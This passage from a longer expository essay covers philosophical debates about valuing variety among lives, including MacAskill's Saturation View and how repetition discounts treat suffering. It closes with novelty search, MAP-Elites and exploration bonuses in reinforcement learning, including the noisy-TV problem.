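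The view therefore denies only that barely good lives could outrank every excellent world. A steeper discount would also keep smaller excellent worlds from being outranked, but it would make the view depart from the total view in more ordinary cases. Spears and Stefánsson raised a similar dilemma for variable-value theories.

### The ceiling and small probabilities

An objective is fanatical if, for any guaranteed good outcome and any probability above zero, it ranks a gamble with that probability of winning some good enough prize above the guarantee. Maximizing expected total welfare is a fanatical objective because the prize can always be made large enough to outweigh the low probability of winning it.

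A ceiling on value prevents this. If no world can be worth more than V_max, a gamble with probability *p* of a great outcome and nothing otherwise is worth at most *p* × V_max. A guaranteed world B is better whenever *p* is less than V(B) ÷ V_max. In the nine-cell model, a guaranteed world worth 7.90 is better than any gamble with less than about an 88% chance of success.

A very high ceiling gives modest outcomes much less protection. If 10^24 non-overlapping types can each contribute 10^36 points, V_max is 10^60. A guarantee of ten billion lives at level 100, worth 10^12, would then be worth less than a 1 in 10^47 chance of a nearly perfect world. The view is not fanatical in the strict sense, but an optimizer following it could still take gambles with an extraordinarily small chance of success.

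Forethought also uses the ceiling to answer an argument for fanaticism. In the argument, someone with a guaranteed good outcome can trade it for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare and a 0.1% chance of nothing. Accepting seems reasonable, and so does accepting the same offer again. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 5 billion trillion.

Under the Saturation View, the optimizer eventually stops accepting trades. If every cell in the nine-cell model starts with an intensity of 1, it accepts the first three trades and rejects the fourth, because by then the cells are so close to saturation that another tenfold increase in welfare would add less than 0.1% to the score.

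A commenter on Forethought's summary asked why value should have a ceiling, when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but never stops rising. The choice can change which world scores higher. Suppose every cell in one world has an intensity of 1,000. With a ceiling on each cell, no world of barely good lives can score higher than that one. If φ were the natural logarithm of *x* + 1, a world of just over 10^30 lives at level 0.001 would score higher.

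MacAskill answers that the space of different kinds of value is limited. That supports a limit on the number of different regions in the space, but it doesn't explain why the value each region can contribute should also be limited. For that he relies on the intuition that no number of copies of one excellent life could be better than a sufficiently rich and varied world. Someone who thinks each new happy person adds a meaningful amount of value, however many similar people exist, will not share this intuition.

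### Infinite worlds

On the total view, a universe with infinitely many good lives already has infinite value, so preventing a famine would not make it better. If it also contains infinitely many bad lives, its total is undefined. The Saturation View gives every such world a finite score, provided the formula allows infinite intensities. In the nine-cell model, infinitely many copies of one side type score exactly 6. Adding one life at level 6 on the opposite side raises three cells from 0 to 0.5, which brings the score to 7.5.

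Where and when the lives occur makes no difference. Forethought contrasts this with expansionism, which compares infinite worlds by adding up welfare in ever larger regions. Expansionism can favour a universe with more suffering because its identical utopian planets are an inch closer together.

The view still faces the earlier objection that an infinite and varied universe may already have every type at its maximum value, so nothing anyone did could improve it. A commenter on Forethought's summary added that murder would make no difference to its value either. MacAskill concedes that we may well live in such a universe.

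One of his responses is to accept that a perfect world could not get any better. He leans towards another, which uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. A region with infinite intensity then falls infinitesimally short of its ceiling, so another good life still adds an infinitesimal amount of value.

This restores the judgement that saving a life is good, but comparisons between hyperreal numbers can depend on an arbitrary choice of a mathematical object called an ultrafilter. MacAskill considers this a minor problem because the ultrafilter would affect only comparisons between worlds with the same ordinary score, but in a fully saturated universe, every human choice would be between such worlds.

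### Lives elsewhere

The footprint of a population is the part of the space that it lights at all. If two populations have footprints that do not overlap, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. If a third population's footprint overlaps with neither of two others, adding it to each can't change which of the two is better. Both properties are restricted forms of separability.

No two populations of good lives meet this condition in the nine-cell model, because every type lights the central cell. On a grid with trillions of trillions of cells, most small populations would meet it. MacAskill compares the total view to Newtonian physics, which is accurate in normal conditions and fails in extreme ones.

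Tobias Häberli, another commenter on Forethought's summary, thinks this understates the problem. If enough similar people exist elsewhere, a new person's deep and happy life adds almost nothing. We may be unable to find out whether distant aliens have experiences like ours, yet the answer could radically change how much our actions matter. Häberli also argues that defenders of the view can't dismiss the objection for involving enormous numbers, since the Repugnant Conclusion does too.

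MacAskill has a more speculative reply. Parfit held that what matters in survival is a kind of psychological connection between a person now and a person later. If this connection doesn't require a causal link, a person could also have it with a near duplicate in another galaxy. The two would then be, to some degree, parts of one life, and the claim that parts of a life can affect one another's value is less controversial. However, few people would find the idea that they share a life with a distant duplicate easier to believe than separability.

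### The descent to worse lives

An optimizer following the Saturation View gains nothing by making a worse version of the same type. For example, a level 9 gardener lights the same region as a level 10 gardener, but less brightly. The optimizer therefore makes the best available version of each type, and quality falls only when it moves on to types whose best versions are worse.

If all lives require the same resources, the optimizer compares how much one more life of each type would add. That amount is roughly the life's welfare multiplied by the slope of the saturation function, which is how steeply illumination still rises with intensity around that type. The table shows how full the best type is when a worse type first becomes worth adding, assuming that types have equal maximum values and do not overlap. Forethought suggests the softer curve, φ(*x*) = *x* ÷ (1 + *x*^10)^(1/10).

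| Welfare of the new type, relative to the best | Best type's share of its maximum, with *x* ÷ (*x* + 1) | Best type's share of its maximum, with the softer curve |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 79% |
| 50% | 29% | 93% |
| 10% | 68% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 90% | 99.8% |

Early copies keep nearly all their value on the softer curve, so worse types are introduced much later, but then in quicker succession. Between the introduction of types 90% as good as the best and types 10% as good, the number of lives of the best type grows by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with 40 for *x* ÷ (*x* + 1).

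Whether the optimizer gets that far depends on its resources and on how many excellent types there are. Suppose there are 10^24 types, and one in a million is almost as good as the best. If each of these can contribute 10^36 points, together they can contribute 10^54, which is about 10^52 lives at level 100. An optimizer that could create fewer lives than that would have little reason to create worse ones. With unlimited resources, it would eventually fill every region, including the one for barely good lives. It would never create a life below zero for the sake of novelty, because bad lives only subtract from the score.

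In his replies for Forethought, MacAskill draws two practical conclusions. First, a future full of joyful and diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if those lives were all broadly human, with no AI or alien-like forms of life. Second, people may need to coordinate to achieve variety. If everyone independently pursues the best possible life, they may all choose the same one. People who value variety might prefer an agreement under which different groups live very differently, even though some of them would then have slightly worse lives than they could have had.

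### Roller-coaster lives

Low-welfare confinement is least plausible for lives in which great joys narrowly outweigh great suffering. As a commenter on Forethought's summary noted, such lives can have as much variety as anyone likes. If the units are whole lives, MacAskill can insist that these lives still don't differ in the ways that matter, but this reply relies entirely on his first defence of confinement.

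He prefers to score experiences, which makes confinement more plausible but allows a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose each person has one joy at level 10 and 1,110 minor discomforts at −0.009, for a net welfare of 0.01. If there are enough of these people and their joys cover every outer type in the nine-cell model, the joys score almost 9. The discomforts all have the central type and subtract at most 1, leaving almost 8. This is more than the 7.90 scored by eight different experiences at level 9 with no pain.

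An excellent world that scores above 8 would still be better than any number of these people. In a realistic version of the theory, however, minor discomforts might cover such a small region that only a nearly perfect world would be better than any number of such people. MacAskill accepts this result because it doesn't seem repugnant to him, and he is commissioning research on whether other people agree.

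### Unusual people, tycoons and copied lives

Scoring experiences also reduces the bias towards people with unusual lives. One commenter asked whether having an identical twin with a very similar life made them worth less. If the discount is gentle, a single near copy makes almost no difference, but the question of principle remains.

Another commenter argued that giving one person an M&M could be better than giving infinitely many people lives of perfect bliss, if nobody had ever eaten anything like an M&M and that kind of bliss was already common. The nine-cell model gives similar results with finite numbers. If 600,000 people of one side type live at level 10, a pleasure at level 0.01 on the opposite side adds more than 1,600 times as much value as another 600,000 of those lives. With a gentler discount, such cases would still occur, but only at much larger populations.

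The earlier example of the wealthy tycoon came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who worried that the view favours inequality. MacAskill replied that inequality is never good if variety stays the same, but the case of the million people at level 1 shows that this is true only if variety is defined more narrowly. In that case, the score is higher when one unusual person is ten times better off than everyone else, even though nobody's type changes. In the full formula, inequality can be better even among people of the same type if reach grows with welfare, because a better-off life then lights a larger region more brightly.

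Scoring experiences also weakens the view's objection to a monoculture of people. A commenter on Forethought's summary imagined a "master of all trades" whose life includes friendship, romance, scholarship, art and every other major kind of good experience. If one such life covered all the outer types in the nine-cell model, endless copies of it would approach a score of 9, as would a world of very different specialists.

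MacAskill could reply that one life can contain only a tiny fraction of trillions of trillions of types. But the commenter also worried about dividing the space so finely. An ascetic who paints only one kind of picture would then add something new, and so would every other narrow specialist. An optimizer might end up collecting permutations of good lives, largely regardless of whether the differences between them matter.

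## What diversity terms do with suffering

A repetition discount makes the hundredth copy of a happy life worth less than the first. An objective also needs a rule for the hundredth copy of a miserable life, and every rule philosophers have considered has unwelcome results.

### Four rules for bad lives

Suppose a disaster leaves a planner with four possible outcomes, and every life in them is worse than nothing. The planner could use any of these rules:

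- Reward variety: add up everyone's welfare, then add 5 points for each type of life.
- Ignore variety: add up everyone's welfare.
- Penalise variety: add up everyone's welfare, then subtract 5 points for each type of life.
- Discount repetition: count each further copy of a life half as much as the one before.

Bold marks the highest score under each rule.

| Outcome | Reward variety | Ignore variety | Penalise variety | Discount repetition |
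|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different lives at −7 | **−6** | −21 | −36 | −21 |
| Two different lives at −9 | −8 | **−18** | −28 | −18 |
| One life at −20 | −15 | −20 | **−25** | −20 |
| Three copies of a life at −10 | −25 | −30 | −35 | **−17.5** |

Each rule selects a different outcome. The rule that ignores variety selects the outcome with the least total suffering, and the rule that discounts repetition selects the one with the most. The third copy suffers as much as the first, but the discount counts that suffering as 2.5 points instead of 10.

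Penalising variety and discounting repetition both favour sameness among people who suffer. Under the penalty, each additional identical victim still counts in full, but under the discount each one counts for less than the last.

An empty world scores zero, so all four rules would rank it above these outcomes if the planner could choose it. But under the rule that rewards variety, as under the novelty bonus described earlier, creating other bad lives can raise the score. For example, a single life of a new type at −4 would raise it by 1.

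### Counting variety only among good experiences

Most measures of diversity do not depend on welfare. Under them, an unusual torture counts as much as an equally unusual joy, so an objective that adds such a measure to total welfare rewards variety in suffering unless its designer prevents this.

Livermore uses "experience diversity" for an approach that rewards differences among all experiences, including bad ones, and thinks it violates an anti-sadism constraint. Suppose the same person could have either a common life at level 10 or a completely new kind of life at −2. If novelty earns 15 points, the new life scores 13 and the objective selects it, although the suffering helps nobody. Livermore prefers "well-being diversity", which counts only differences among good experiences. The new life then scores −2, so the objective selects the common life.

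Livermore also considers penalising variety among bad experiences. By symmetry, if happiness fills more of the world when it takes many forms, suffering may fill less of it when it takes few. But the harm of suffering may not depend on how common it is. A penalty can also favour having more victims. If each type subtracts 5 points, three copies of a life at −4 score −17 and two different lives at −4 score −18, so the planner would accept a third victim to avoid a second kind of suffering. Livermore therefore counts all suffering the same way, whether common or rare.

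Livermore acknowledges that this asymmetry between happiness and suffering may seem ad hoc, an objection Timmerman and Pereira raised against any version of Bramble's theory that discounts repeated pleasures but not repeated pains. He answers that there is no obvious reason why unequal treatment needs a justification and equal treatment doesn't. We try to maximize well-being and minimize suffering, so we might also care about variety in one and not the other. If the asymmetry does need a justification, he thinks the anti-sadism constraint provides one.

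The commenter on Forethought's summary who compared two tortures was unsure whether such an asymmetry is justified. Livermore's answer shows that his view is consistent, but it doesn't remove the commenter's suspicion that people like variety only because they have often enjoyed it. If the suspicion is right, it would also explain why people see no value in a variety of tortures.

Another worry is that a rule that changes at zero looks arbitrary, because experiences form a continuum from good to bad. But the rule need not make value jump at zero. Repeated moments at levels 0.01 and −0.01 both have almost no effect on the score, even if only one of them is discounted.

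Valuing variety only among good experiences can still indirectly preserve suffering. Livermore imagines a Managed Nature Program that would control wild animal populations with contraceptives, feed predators a vegetarian diet and give them toys to chase. Even if the program reduced suffering more cheaply than new rules for humane farming, he thinks the value of diversity could be a reason to reject it, because it might partly domesticate wild animals and make their experiences less varied. On his preferred rule, the terror of being hunted adds no value through variety. But preserving varied good experiences would also preserve that terror if those experiences depended on a way of life that includes it.

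### Diverse Hell and Uniform Hell

MacAskill tests intuitions about varied suffering with two imaginary hells that mirror Variety and Homogeneity. In Diverse Hell, Satan creates an enormous number of people who each endure a different form of torture, and some suffer slightly more than others. Uniform Hell has the same number of people, all copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell.

In his draft for Forethought, MacAskill says Diverse Hell seems worse to him, but the intuition is less clear than it is for good lives. Traditional depictions of hell give this intuition mixed support. Dante's *Inferno* and the Buddhist Naraka contain many different torments, although this is partly because each punishment must fit a sin. In Greek myth, Sisyphus pushes the same boulder up a hill forever, and the monotony is part of what makes his punishment frightening.

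Suppose the same three people exist in both hells, at levels −97, −98 and −99 in Diverse Hell and all at −99 in Uniform Hell. Anyone who thinks Diverse Hell is worse must think that making two of them suffer more would improve the world. Thornley objected to Variety because it makes somebody worse off and benefits nobody. The objection seems even stronger here, because the people made worse off are already being tortured.

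### MacAskill's options for negative value

The draft considers three ways to extend the Saturation View to bad lives:

- Linear: good lives saturate, but suffering adds up without limit.
- Symmetric: good and bad lives both saturate, and the lower limit on value is as far from zero as the upper limit.
- Lower floor: both saturate, but the lower limit is further from zero than the upper limit.

The linear option counts all suffering in full, as Livermore recommends, but it works badly alongside a ceiling on happiness. In the nine-cell model, good lives add at most 9 points. If bad lives subtract their full welfare, a thousand people at −0.009, whose lives are almost worth living, subtract 9 points, enough to cancel out any possible utopia.

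MacAskill points out an even stranger implication, that any amount of terrible suffering is better than some outcome with a much larger amount of bliss and enough lives just below zero. An optimizer could prefer guaranteed terrible suffering to near-certain bliss with a minuscule chance of enough such lives. It would also devote itself to preventing the worst possible outcomes, however unlikely.

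The theory was meant partly to avoid judgements like these about good lives. On the total view, any excellent population is worse than some world that combines extreme suffering with enough lives barely worth living, a result called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For example, a hundred people at level 100 have a total welfare of 10,000, while a million people at −100 and 100,010,001 people at level 1 have a total of 10,001. The Saturation View avoids this because barely good lives can add only a limited amount, less than 1 point in the nine-cell model. The linear option would bring back a similar problem for barely bad lives.

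The symmetric option allows a good enough world to outweigh any given hell, but a lower floor does not. If bad lives in the nine-cell model could subtract up to 18 points, no population of good lives could outweigh a hell that subtracted 10. MacAskill finds it natural to think that the worst possible world is further from zero than the best. He notes that this leads to a weak form of lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism, on which no amount of happiness can make up for enough suffering. He is not sure whether that is a problem or an advantage.

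The symmetric option and the lower floor can both rank Diverse Hell below Uniform Hell. For people who reject that ranking, MacAskill suggests another version in his replies for Forethought, in which there are many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience. On this version, a variety of tortures is no worse than the same amount of suffering in a single form.

### Cheap suffering

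If the badness of suffering saturates, more suffering of a familiar kind adds almost nothing to it. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and MacAskill considers the difficulty of handling very bad worlds the strongest argument against his theory.

The problem arises in the nine-cell model when a million people of one side type live at level −10, which subtracts almost 6 points. A second million identical lives would subtract less than two millionths of a point more, and even an unlimited number of additional lives, counting that second million, would subtract less than four millionths. If the world contains no good lives, creating one person at level 0.009 would add almost 0.009 points. An optimizer would therefore create another million lives of torture if that were the only way to create one life barely worth living.

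Tobias Häberli, commenting on Forethought's summary, objects that torture is no less bad for the victim because somebody else has already suffered similarly. The commenter who proposed the M&M example similarly argues that if saturation applies to bad lives too, it could be good to move infinitely many people from familiar bliss to familiar torment so that one person could taste the first M&M.

Treating all suffering as one type makes the problem worse. Suppose existing victims of one corner type have a combined welfare of −9,000, and the optimizer can create a person at −9 with the opposite corner type. If the objective distinguishes types of suffering, this person subtracts about 2.1 points from the score. If it treats all suffering as one type, spread equally over the nine cells, the same person subtracts less than one hundred-thousandth of a point. This version makes Diverse Hell no worse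 than an equal amount of uniform suffering, but once enough suffering of any kind exists, adding more of any kind barely lowers the score.

The limits can also give suffering too much weight. Suppose good lives bring a world within a thousandth of a point of the maximum, and only one person suffers. If that person has a corner type and their welfare falls from −1 to −1.1, the score falls by about 0.06. No benefit to anyone else, however large, could make up for this. MacAskill accepts that his theory violates the principle that some fixed, large enough benefit always outweighs a small loss to someone badly off. He keeps a version of the principle restricted to benefits in regions that are still far from saturated.

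MacAskill argues that every theory with a lower limit on value has similar trouble with suffering if it recommends maximizing expected value. Suppose it is equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or already contains enormous suffering. You can do nothing, or take an action that creates one life barely worth living if the universe is otherwise empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't.

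Let *g* be the value that the good life would add, and let *h* be the distance between the suffering universe's value and the lower limit. The trillion bad lives can't subtract more than *h*, so the expected gain from acting is at least (*g* − *h*) ÷ 2. If there is already enough suffering that *h* is smaller than *g*, then under the theory, acting is the better choice. This argument doesn't depend on a repetition discount or on whether the victims are alike.

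MacAskill concludes that we have to accept fanaticism, give up maximizing expected value, or accept that additional suffering can count for very little. A very gentle discount and an extremely low floor would limit this last problem to worlds with astronomical numbers of near copies, where our intuitions may be unreliable. But lowering the floor also gives tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes more influence over what an optimizer does.

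### Repeated pain within one life

The best case for discounting repeated suffering may come from minor pains that people stop minding. In *Passé Pains*, Bramble discusses people who no longer care about the discomfort of a vaccination or a turbulent flight, monks who become indifferent to pain after years of meditation, and athletes who enjoy the pain of exertion. They still feel the pain, but it doesn't seem bad for them.

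The philosopher Gwen Bradford explains such cases by saying that a person's attitude can cancel the badness of a pain. Bramble thinks this gets the explanation backwards. On his view, the pain has stopped adding anything qualitatively new to the person's life, and their indifference is a fitting response to this. Repeated pain can still do harm indirectly, for example by making it hard to work.

This explanation is plausible for vaccinations but much less so for torture, since few people become indifferent to repeated torture. It also depends on the person's own past experience. A person who has never felt a certain pain can't find it familiar just because a stranger has felt it, so Bramble's argument doesn't support discounting repeated suffering across separate lives.

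### Identical farms for shrimp

An online essay about shrimp farming discounts the moral weight of separate lives that resemble one another, and proposes making farms more alike. It starts from the puzzle of whether slicing a computer in two creates a second mind. Its answer is that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so killing a simulated mind is wrong in proportion to how much it differs from the most similar mind running at the time. On this view, duplicate lives have no moral weight of their own.

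According to the essay, people kill about 500 billion farmed shrimp and about 25 trillion wild ones a year. The author guesses that there are 10,000 meaningfully different shrimp minds at birth and a million possible environments for each, which gives 10 billion distinct lives. There might be only a few million distinct experiences on farms, so more than 99.99% of farmed shrimp would be duplicates. The author calls these estimates complete guesses and says the argument would no longer matter in practice if the number of distinct lives were a few orders of magnitude higher.

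If the guesses are right, improving conditions on 10% of farms achieves almost nothing, because the same bad lives still occur on the other farms. A much smaller improvement on every farm would be better, because it could eliminate some kinds of bad life. Making all farms identical could also count as an improvement, even if it made the average life worse.

In an example with invented numbers, a billion shrimp live a million distinct lives, all at welfare level −1. Standardizing the farms reduces this to a thousand distinct lives, all at −5. Total welfare falls from −1 billion to −5 billion, but if duplicates count for nothing, the score rises from −1 million to −5,000. In the ideal case, the author suggests, trillions of shrimp could live in atomically identical environments, and this would be morally no worse than torturing one.

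The argument has stranger implications if repetitions at different times also count as duplicates. Trillions of shrimp have already suffered on farms, so it would imply that preventing more lives of the same kind achieves nothing. Campaigners should instead try to stop farms from adopting new methods, which might create new kinds of suffering. The author concedes that few people would accept torturing someone for millions of years on the grounds that they had already experienced the same torture.

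One commenter objected that creating a copy of a torture victim would be horrible and saw no reason why the copy's pain should matter less. If it did matter less, an impartial victim who learned that a copy elsewhere was suffering identically would be wrong to object to their own torture. Another commenter imagined a torturer who reassures the victim by promising to make ten billion copies. A participant replied that the theory doesn't make the torture harmless, because all the copies together still count as one victim.

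The first commenter also questioned whether the computer puzzle requires ignoring duplicates. If slicing creates a second mind, that mind has new experiences only as time passes. Destroying half of the computer right after slicing it would therefore prevent the same experiences as destroying half of it without slicing, so there would be no sudden moral difference to explain.

The same commenter doubted that any two shrimp live identical lives. What a shrimp sees may change thirty or more times a second, so two shrimp that have been conscious for a day have almost certainly seen something different. The case for identical farms therefore depends on treating near copies as duplicates, because nearly every shrimp would count in full if the discount applied only to exact copies.

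The Saturation View discounts near copies too, but much more gently. With the soft saturation that MacAskill prefers, 25 trillion shrimp would count almost in full, and standardizing farms in a way that made lives worse would be bad. Applying saturation to suffering would in principle make factory farming less bad than many people assume, as a commenter on MacAskill's replies for Forethought said. But at current numbers the difference would be negligible unless the discount were far steeper or enough similar animals suffered elsewhere in the universe.

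### A wider range of feeling

An essay about two people in sealed rooms raises the concern that valuing variety could widen the range of feeling from pleasure to pain. A life that swings between joy and agony can have the same total welfare as one that stays slightly above neutral, but with much more variety in how good its moments feel. Its author cares more about preventing the worst suffering than about increasing happiness, and sees a wider range as a greater risk.

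Suppose a calm life has six moments at level 1, and a turbulent life has moments at 10, 6, 3, −1, −4 and −8. Both total 6. If each level of feeling counts as a separate type and each repetition of a good moment counts half as much as the one before, the calm life scores about 2 and the turbulent life still scores 6. This calculation counts all suffering in full, so Livermore's rule would not prevent the result.

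Forethought leaves welfare out of its definition of a type, so a change in intensity alone earns no reward. An optimizer could still have an indirect incentive to allow suffering. If creative insight and other deep joys differ in kind from mild pleasures, the optimizer needs them for variety and may accept the suffering that comes with them. The total view also allows suffering in exchange for enough joy, but it adds no value for a joy being of a new kind. If the disvalue of suffering also saturates, the pains that accompany each new joy would count for less as they became more common.

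A commenter on the essay said that if everyone lived the same perfect life, they would volunteer for a worse one, with some suffering, so that the universe contained something different. They would not force such a life on anyone else. An optimizer that decides which lives to create can't get consent from people who don't exist yet.

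## Novelty-seeking in evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

Diversity terms in search algorithms apply to a population of candidate solutions, such as robot designs, or a population of situations an AI agent has visited. A worse candidate performs a task less well, but this doesn't lower anyone's welfare.

A planner's population is the outcome itself, whereas an engineer often wants one good solution and can delete the rest. For the engineer, poor candidates only use computing time, and keeping them may be worthwhile if changes to them lead to something better.

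### Novelty search

An evolutionary algorithm copies its highest-scoring candidates with random changes, scores the results and repeats. The usual score, called fitness, measures performance or progress towards a goal. Selecting for it can lead to a dead end. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers apart seems like progress, but you have to push them together first to free them.

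Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, propose ignoring the goal and rewarding only behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. They call this novelty search. In one of their experiments, neural networks steer simulated robots through a maze, and a robot's behaviour is simply the place where it stops when time runs out. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run each new robot and record where it stops.
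2. Find the *k* nearest stopping places among the current population and a permanent archive of robots that were highly novel when they first appeared.
3. Calculate the robot's novelty, ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ), where μᵢ is its *i*th-nearest neighbour. In the maze, dist is the squared distance between two stopping places.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
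5. Let the most novel robots reproduce, with random changes to their networks, and repeat until one reaches the goal.

Suppose *k* is 3. A robot in a crowded dead end, at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours, scores 2. A robot in an empty corridor, at squared distances of 90, 100 and 110, scores 100. The second robot is more likely to reproduce, even if it is further from the goal. Scores in the corridor fall as more robots stop there, and the archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already explored.

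Lehman and Stanley compared this rule with a fitness score based on the robot's final distance from the goal, and with random selection. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that solved the maze.

| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

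In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and fitness search about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, and the route to the goal first passes through places much farther from it. Fitness search gets stuck in the dead ends, while novelty search stops favoring them once enough robots have ended there.

Novelty search also did better than fitness search at making a simulated two-legged robot walk. Over 50 runs, its best walkers covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres. At first, the algorithm rewards new ways of falling over. Once it has found the easy ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

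### When novelty is too easy to find

Removing two outer walls from the hard maze almost eliminated novelty search's advantage over fitness search. Robots could now drive into the empty space outside, where setting off at a slightly different angle always led somewhere new, so they could earn novelty indefinitely without learning to avoid walls. Fitness search did no better, and the result therefore doesn't justify returning to it.

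A large number of possible behaviours doesn't always cause this failure. In the enclosed hard maze, Lehman and Stanley also described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of only the last one. This allows vastly more behaviours, but performance did not fall significantly. They suggest this is because their algorithm starts with small networks and gradually adds to them, so it tends to find simple, orderly behaviours before chaotic ones.

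Their other tests show that the search's performance depends heavily on which behaviours count as the same. When they divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all stopping places within a square as identical, the search took about three times as long. When they treated robots as identical if they stopped at the same distance from the goal, it succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. That rule can group a robot in a dead end with one on a useful route, so the search doesn't reward the second robot for being different.

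Harder mazes also reduce novelty search's success rate. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search solved a "very hard" maze in 39 of 50 runs and an "extremely hard" one in 24 of 50, even after the researchers had chosen the best number of neighbours for each maze.

Novelty search does not reward improvements to a solution once it has found one, unless better performance counts as new behaviour. Lehman and Stanley therefore suggest passing promising solutions to an ordinary fitness search, or rewarding novelty and fitness together.

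### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search combines the two by looking for the best solution in each of many categories. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple and influential version called MAP-Elites:

1. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and some features of interest, such as its height and weight.
2. The user divides the range of each feature into intervals, which produces a grid. One cell might be for tall, light robots.
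3. The algorithm generates some random solutions, puts each in the cell that matches its features, and keeps only the best in each cell.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the solution there.
5. It measures the copy's performance and features. If the matching cell is empty, the copy goes in. If the cell is occupied, the copy replaces the occupant only if it performs better.
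6. It repeats the last two steps until it reaches a limit, such as a fixed number of evaluations.

Suppose the best light robot has a speed of 10 and the best heavy robot a speed of 2. A new light robot with a speed of 9 is much faster than the heavy one, but the algorithm would discard it because its cell already contains a faster one. A new heavy robot with a speed of 3 would replace the old one.

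A slow robot may be worth keeping because the user wants one of that kind or wants to know how weight affects speed. It may also be a step towards a better robot. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four solutions from one experiment and found that their lineages often crossed large parts of the grid. A search that kept only the fastest designs might have discarded some of those ancestors.

This rule gives no credit for a second solution in a cell, much like Kent's replication futility. But it also lets any solution into an empty cell, however badly it performs, as if the first item in each category earned an unlimited novelty bonus. A minimum performance requirement would prevent this, just as a welfare floor would.

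The fixed grid also limits how far the average can fall. Filling a fourth cell with a solution at level 2, when the first three contain solutions at 10, 9 and 8, lowers the average from 9 to 7.25. But once every reachable cell is full, the algorithm can only replace solutions with better ones, so the average can only rise. Mouret and Clune consider the fixed grid a drawback because the search can't create new kinds of category, as natural evolution does.

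### Best and average quality

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on simulated soft robots made of muscle, soft tissue and a stiff material like bone. Performance was the distance a robot travelled in ten seconds. The grid had 128 intervals for the proportion of bone and 128 for how much of the available space the robot filled, making 16,384 cells. They compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that rewarded only distance and another that rewarded both distance and diversity, giving all three the same number of evaluations.

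The best robot from MAP-Elites was not significantly better or worse than the best from the other two algorithms. MAP-Elites filled far more cells, but the average quality of its filled cells was significantly lower. Mouret and Clune measured quality by dividing each robot's distance by the best distance any run achieved in the same cell.

A slow, heavy robot therefore doesn't lower the average if no heavy robot can go faster, though it would lower a simple average of the distances. MAP-Elites had a lower average because it had spread its evaluations over many more cells and often had not yet found the best robot of a given kind. Mouret and Clune expect longer runs to close the gap.

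The results were preliminary, with only five to eight completed runs per method. In another of their experiments, which evolved neural networks to recognize patterns, MAP-Elites produced a better top solution and a higher average quality than the alternatives. A diverse archive therefore does not always lower average quality.

### Exploration bonuses

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward. This works badly when rewards are rare, as in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, because an agent that never reaches a reward has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

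total reward = task reward + β × novelty bonus

The number β controls the weight given to novelty. In the simplest method, the agent counts its visits to each state and earns a smaller bonus each time it returns to that state, such as 1/√*n* for the *n*th visit.

Suppose β is 5, one room gives 2 points of task reward on every visit, and the other rooms give none. An agent that looks only one step ahead visits the rewarding room twice, earning 7 points and then about 5.5. A third visit would earn about 4.9, so it goes to a new room for 5 points instead. If there are only a few rooms, these detours eventually end, because a seventh visit to an unrewarding room would earn less than 2 points and the rewarding room always earns more than that. With an endless supply of new rooms, the agent would never return to the rewarding one.

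Counting is hard when the agent sees through a camera, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. Researchers can estimate counts from similar images, but *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that these estimates can vary widely and are complicated to calculate.

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict what the agent will see next, and to use its error as the bonus. The network makes large errors in unfamiliar places and smaller ones as it learns, so the bonus fades without any counting.

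### The noisy-TV problem

Prediction error can also be high because something is random. Suppose a maze contains a television that shows static. The agent can never learn to predict the next image, so watching it always earns a bonus. If each look at the television gives 0.5 points and the *n*th visit to a corridor gives 1/√*n*, the television gives a larger bonus than any corridor the agent has already visited at least four times. An agent with no other reward nearby could keep watching it forever.

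Counting exact images would not help, since each pattern of static is technically new. The objective rewards differences that don't matter, as with the optimizer that makes endless gardeners with different lamps.

Random network distillation, introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), avoids predicting the future. It uses two neural networks. The first, the target, has random settings that never change, and it converts each observation into a list of numbers. The second, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers for the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the squared difference between their outputs:

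bonus = ‖predictor(*x*) − target(*x*)‖²

Suppose the target outputs (0.3, −1.2) for a new room and the predictor outputs (0.1, 0.4). The bonus is 0.2² + 1.6², or 2.6. If training brings the predictor's output to (0.28, −1.1), the bonus falls to about 0.01. *HAC Explore* (2021) reports that the method achieved state-of-the-art results on *Montezuma's Revenge* and similar games.

The target always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor can learn to match it. An agent watching a television that switches randomly between a hundred pictures would eventually stop earning a bonus, even though nobody could predict which picture comes next. If the television showed a new random picture every time, the agent might keep earning a bonus, unless what the predictor learned from some pictures carried over to others.

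But if too much carries over, the bonus also disappears for rooms the agent has never seen. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies this fading as one of the method's two serious drawbacks; the other is its sensitivity to how the random network is set up.

Other remedies try to separate what the agent hasn't learned from what it can't learn:

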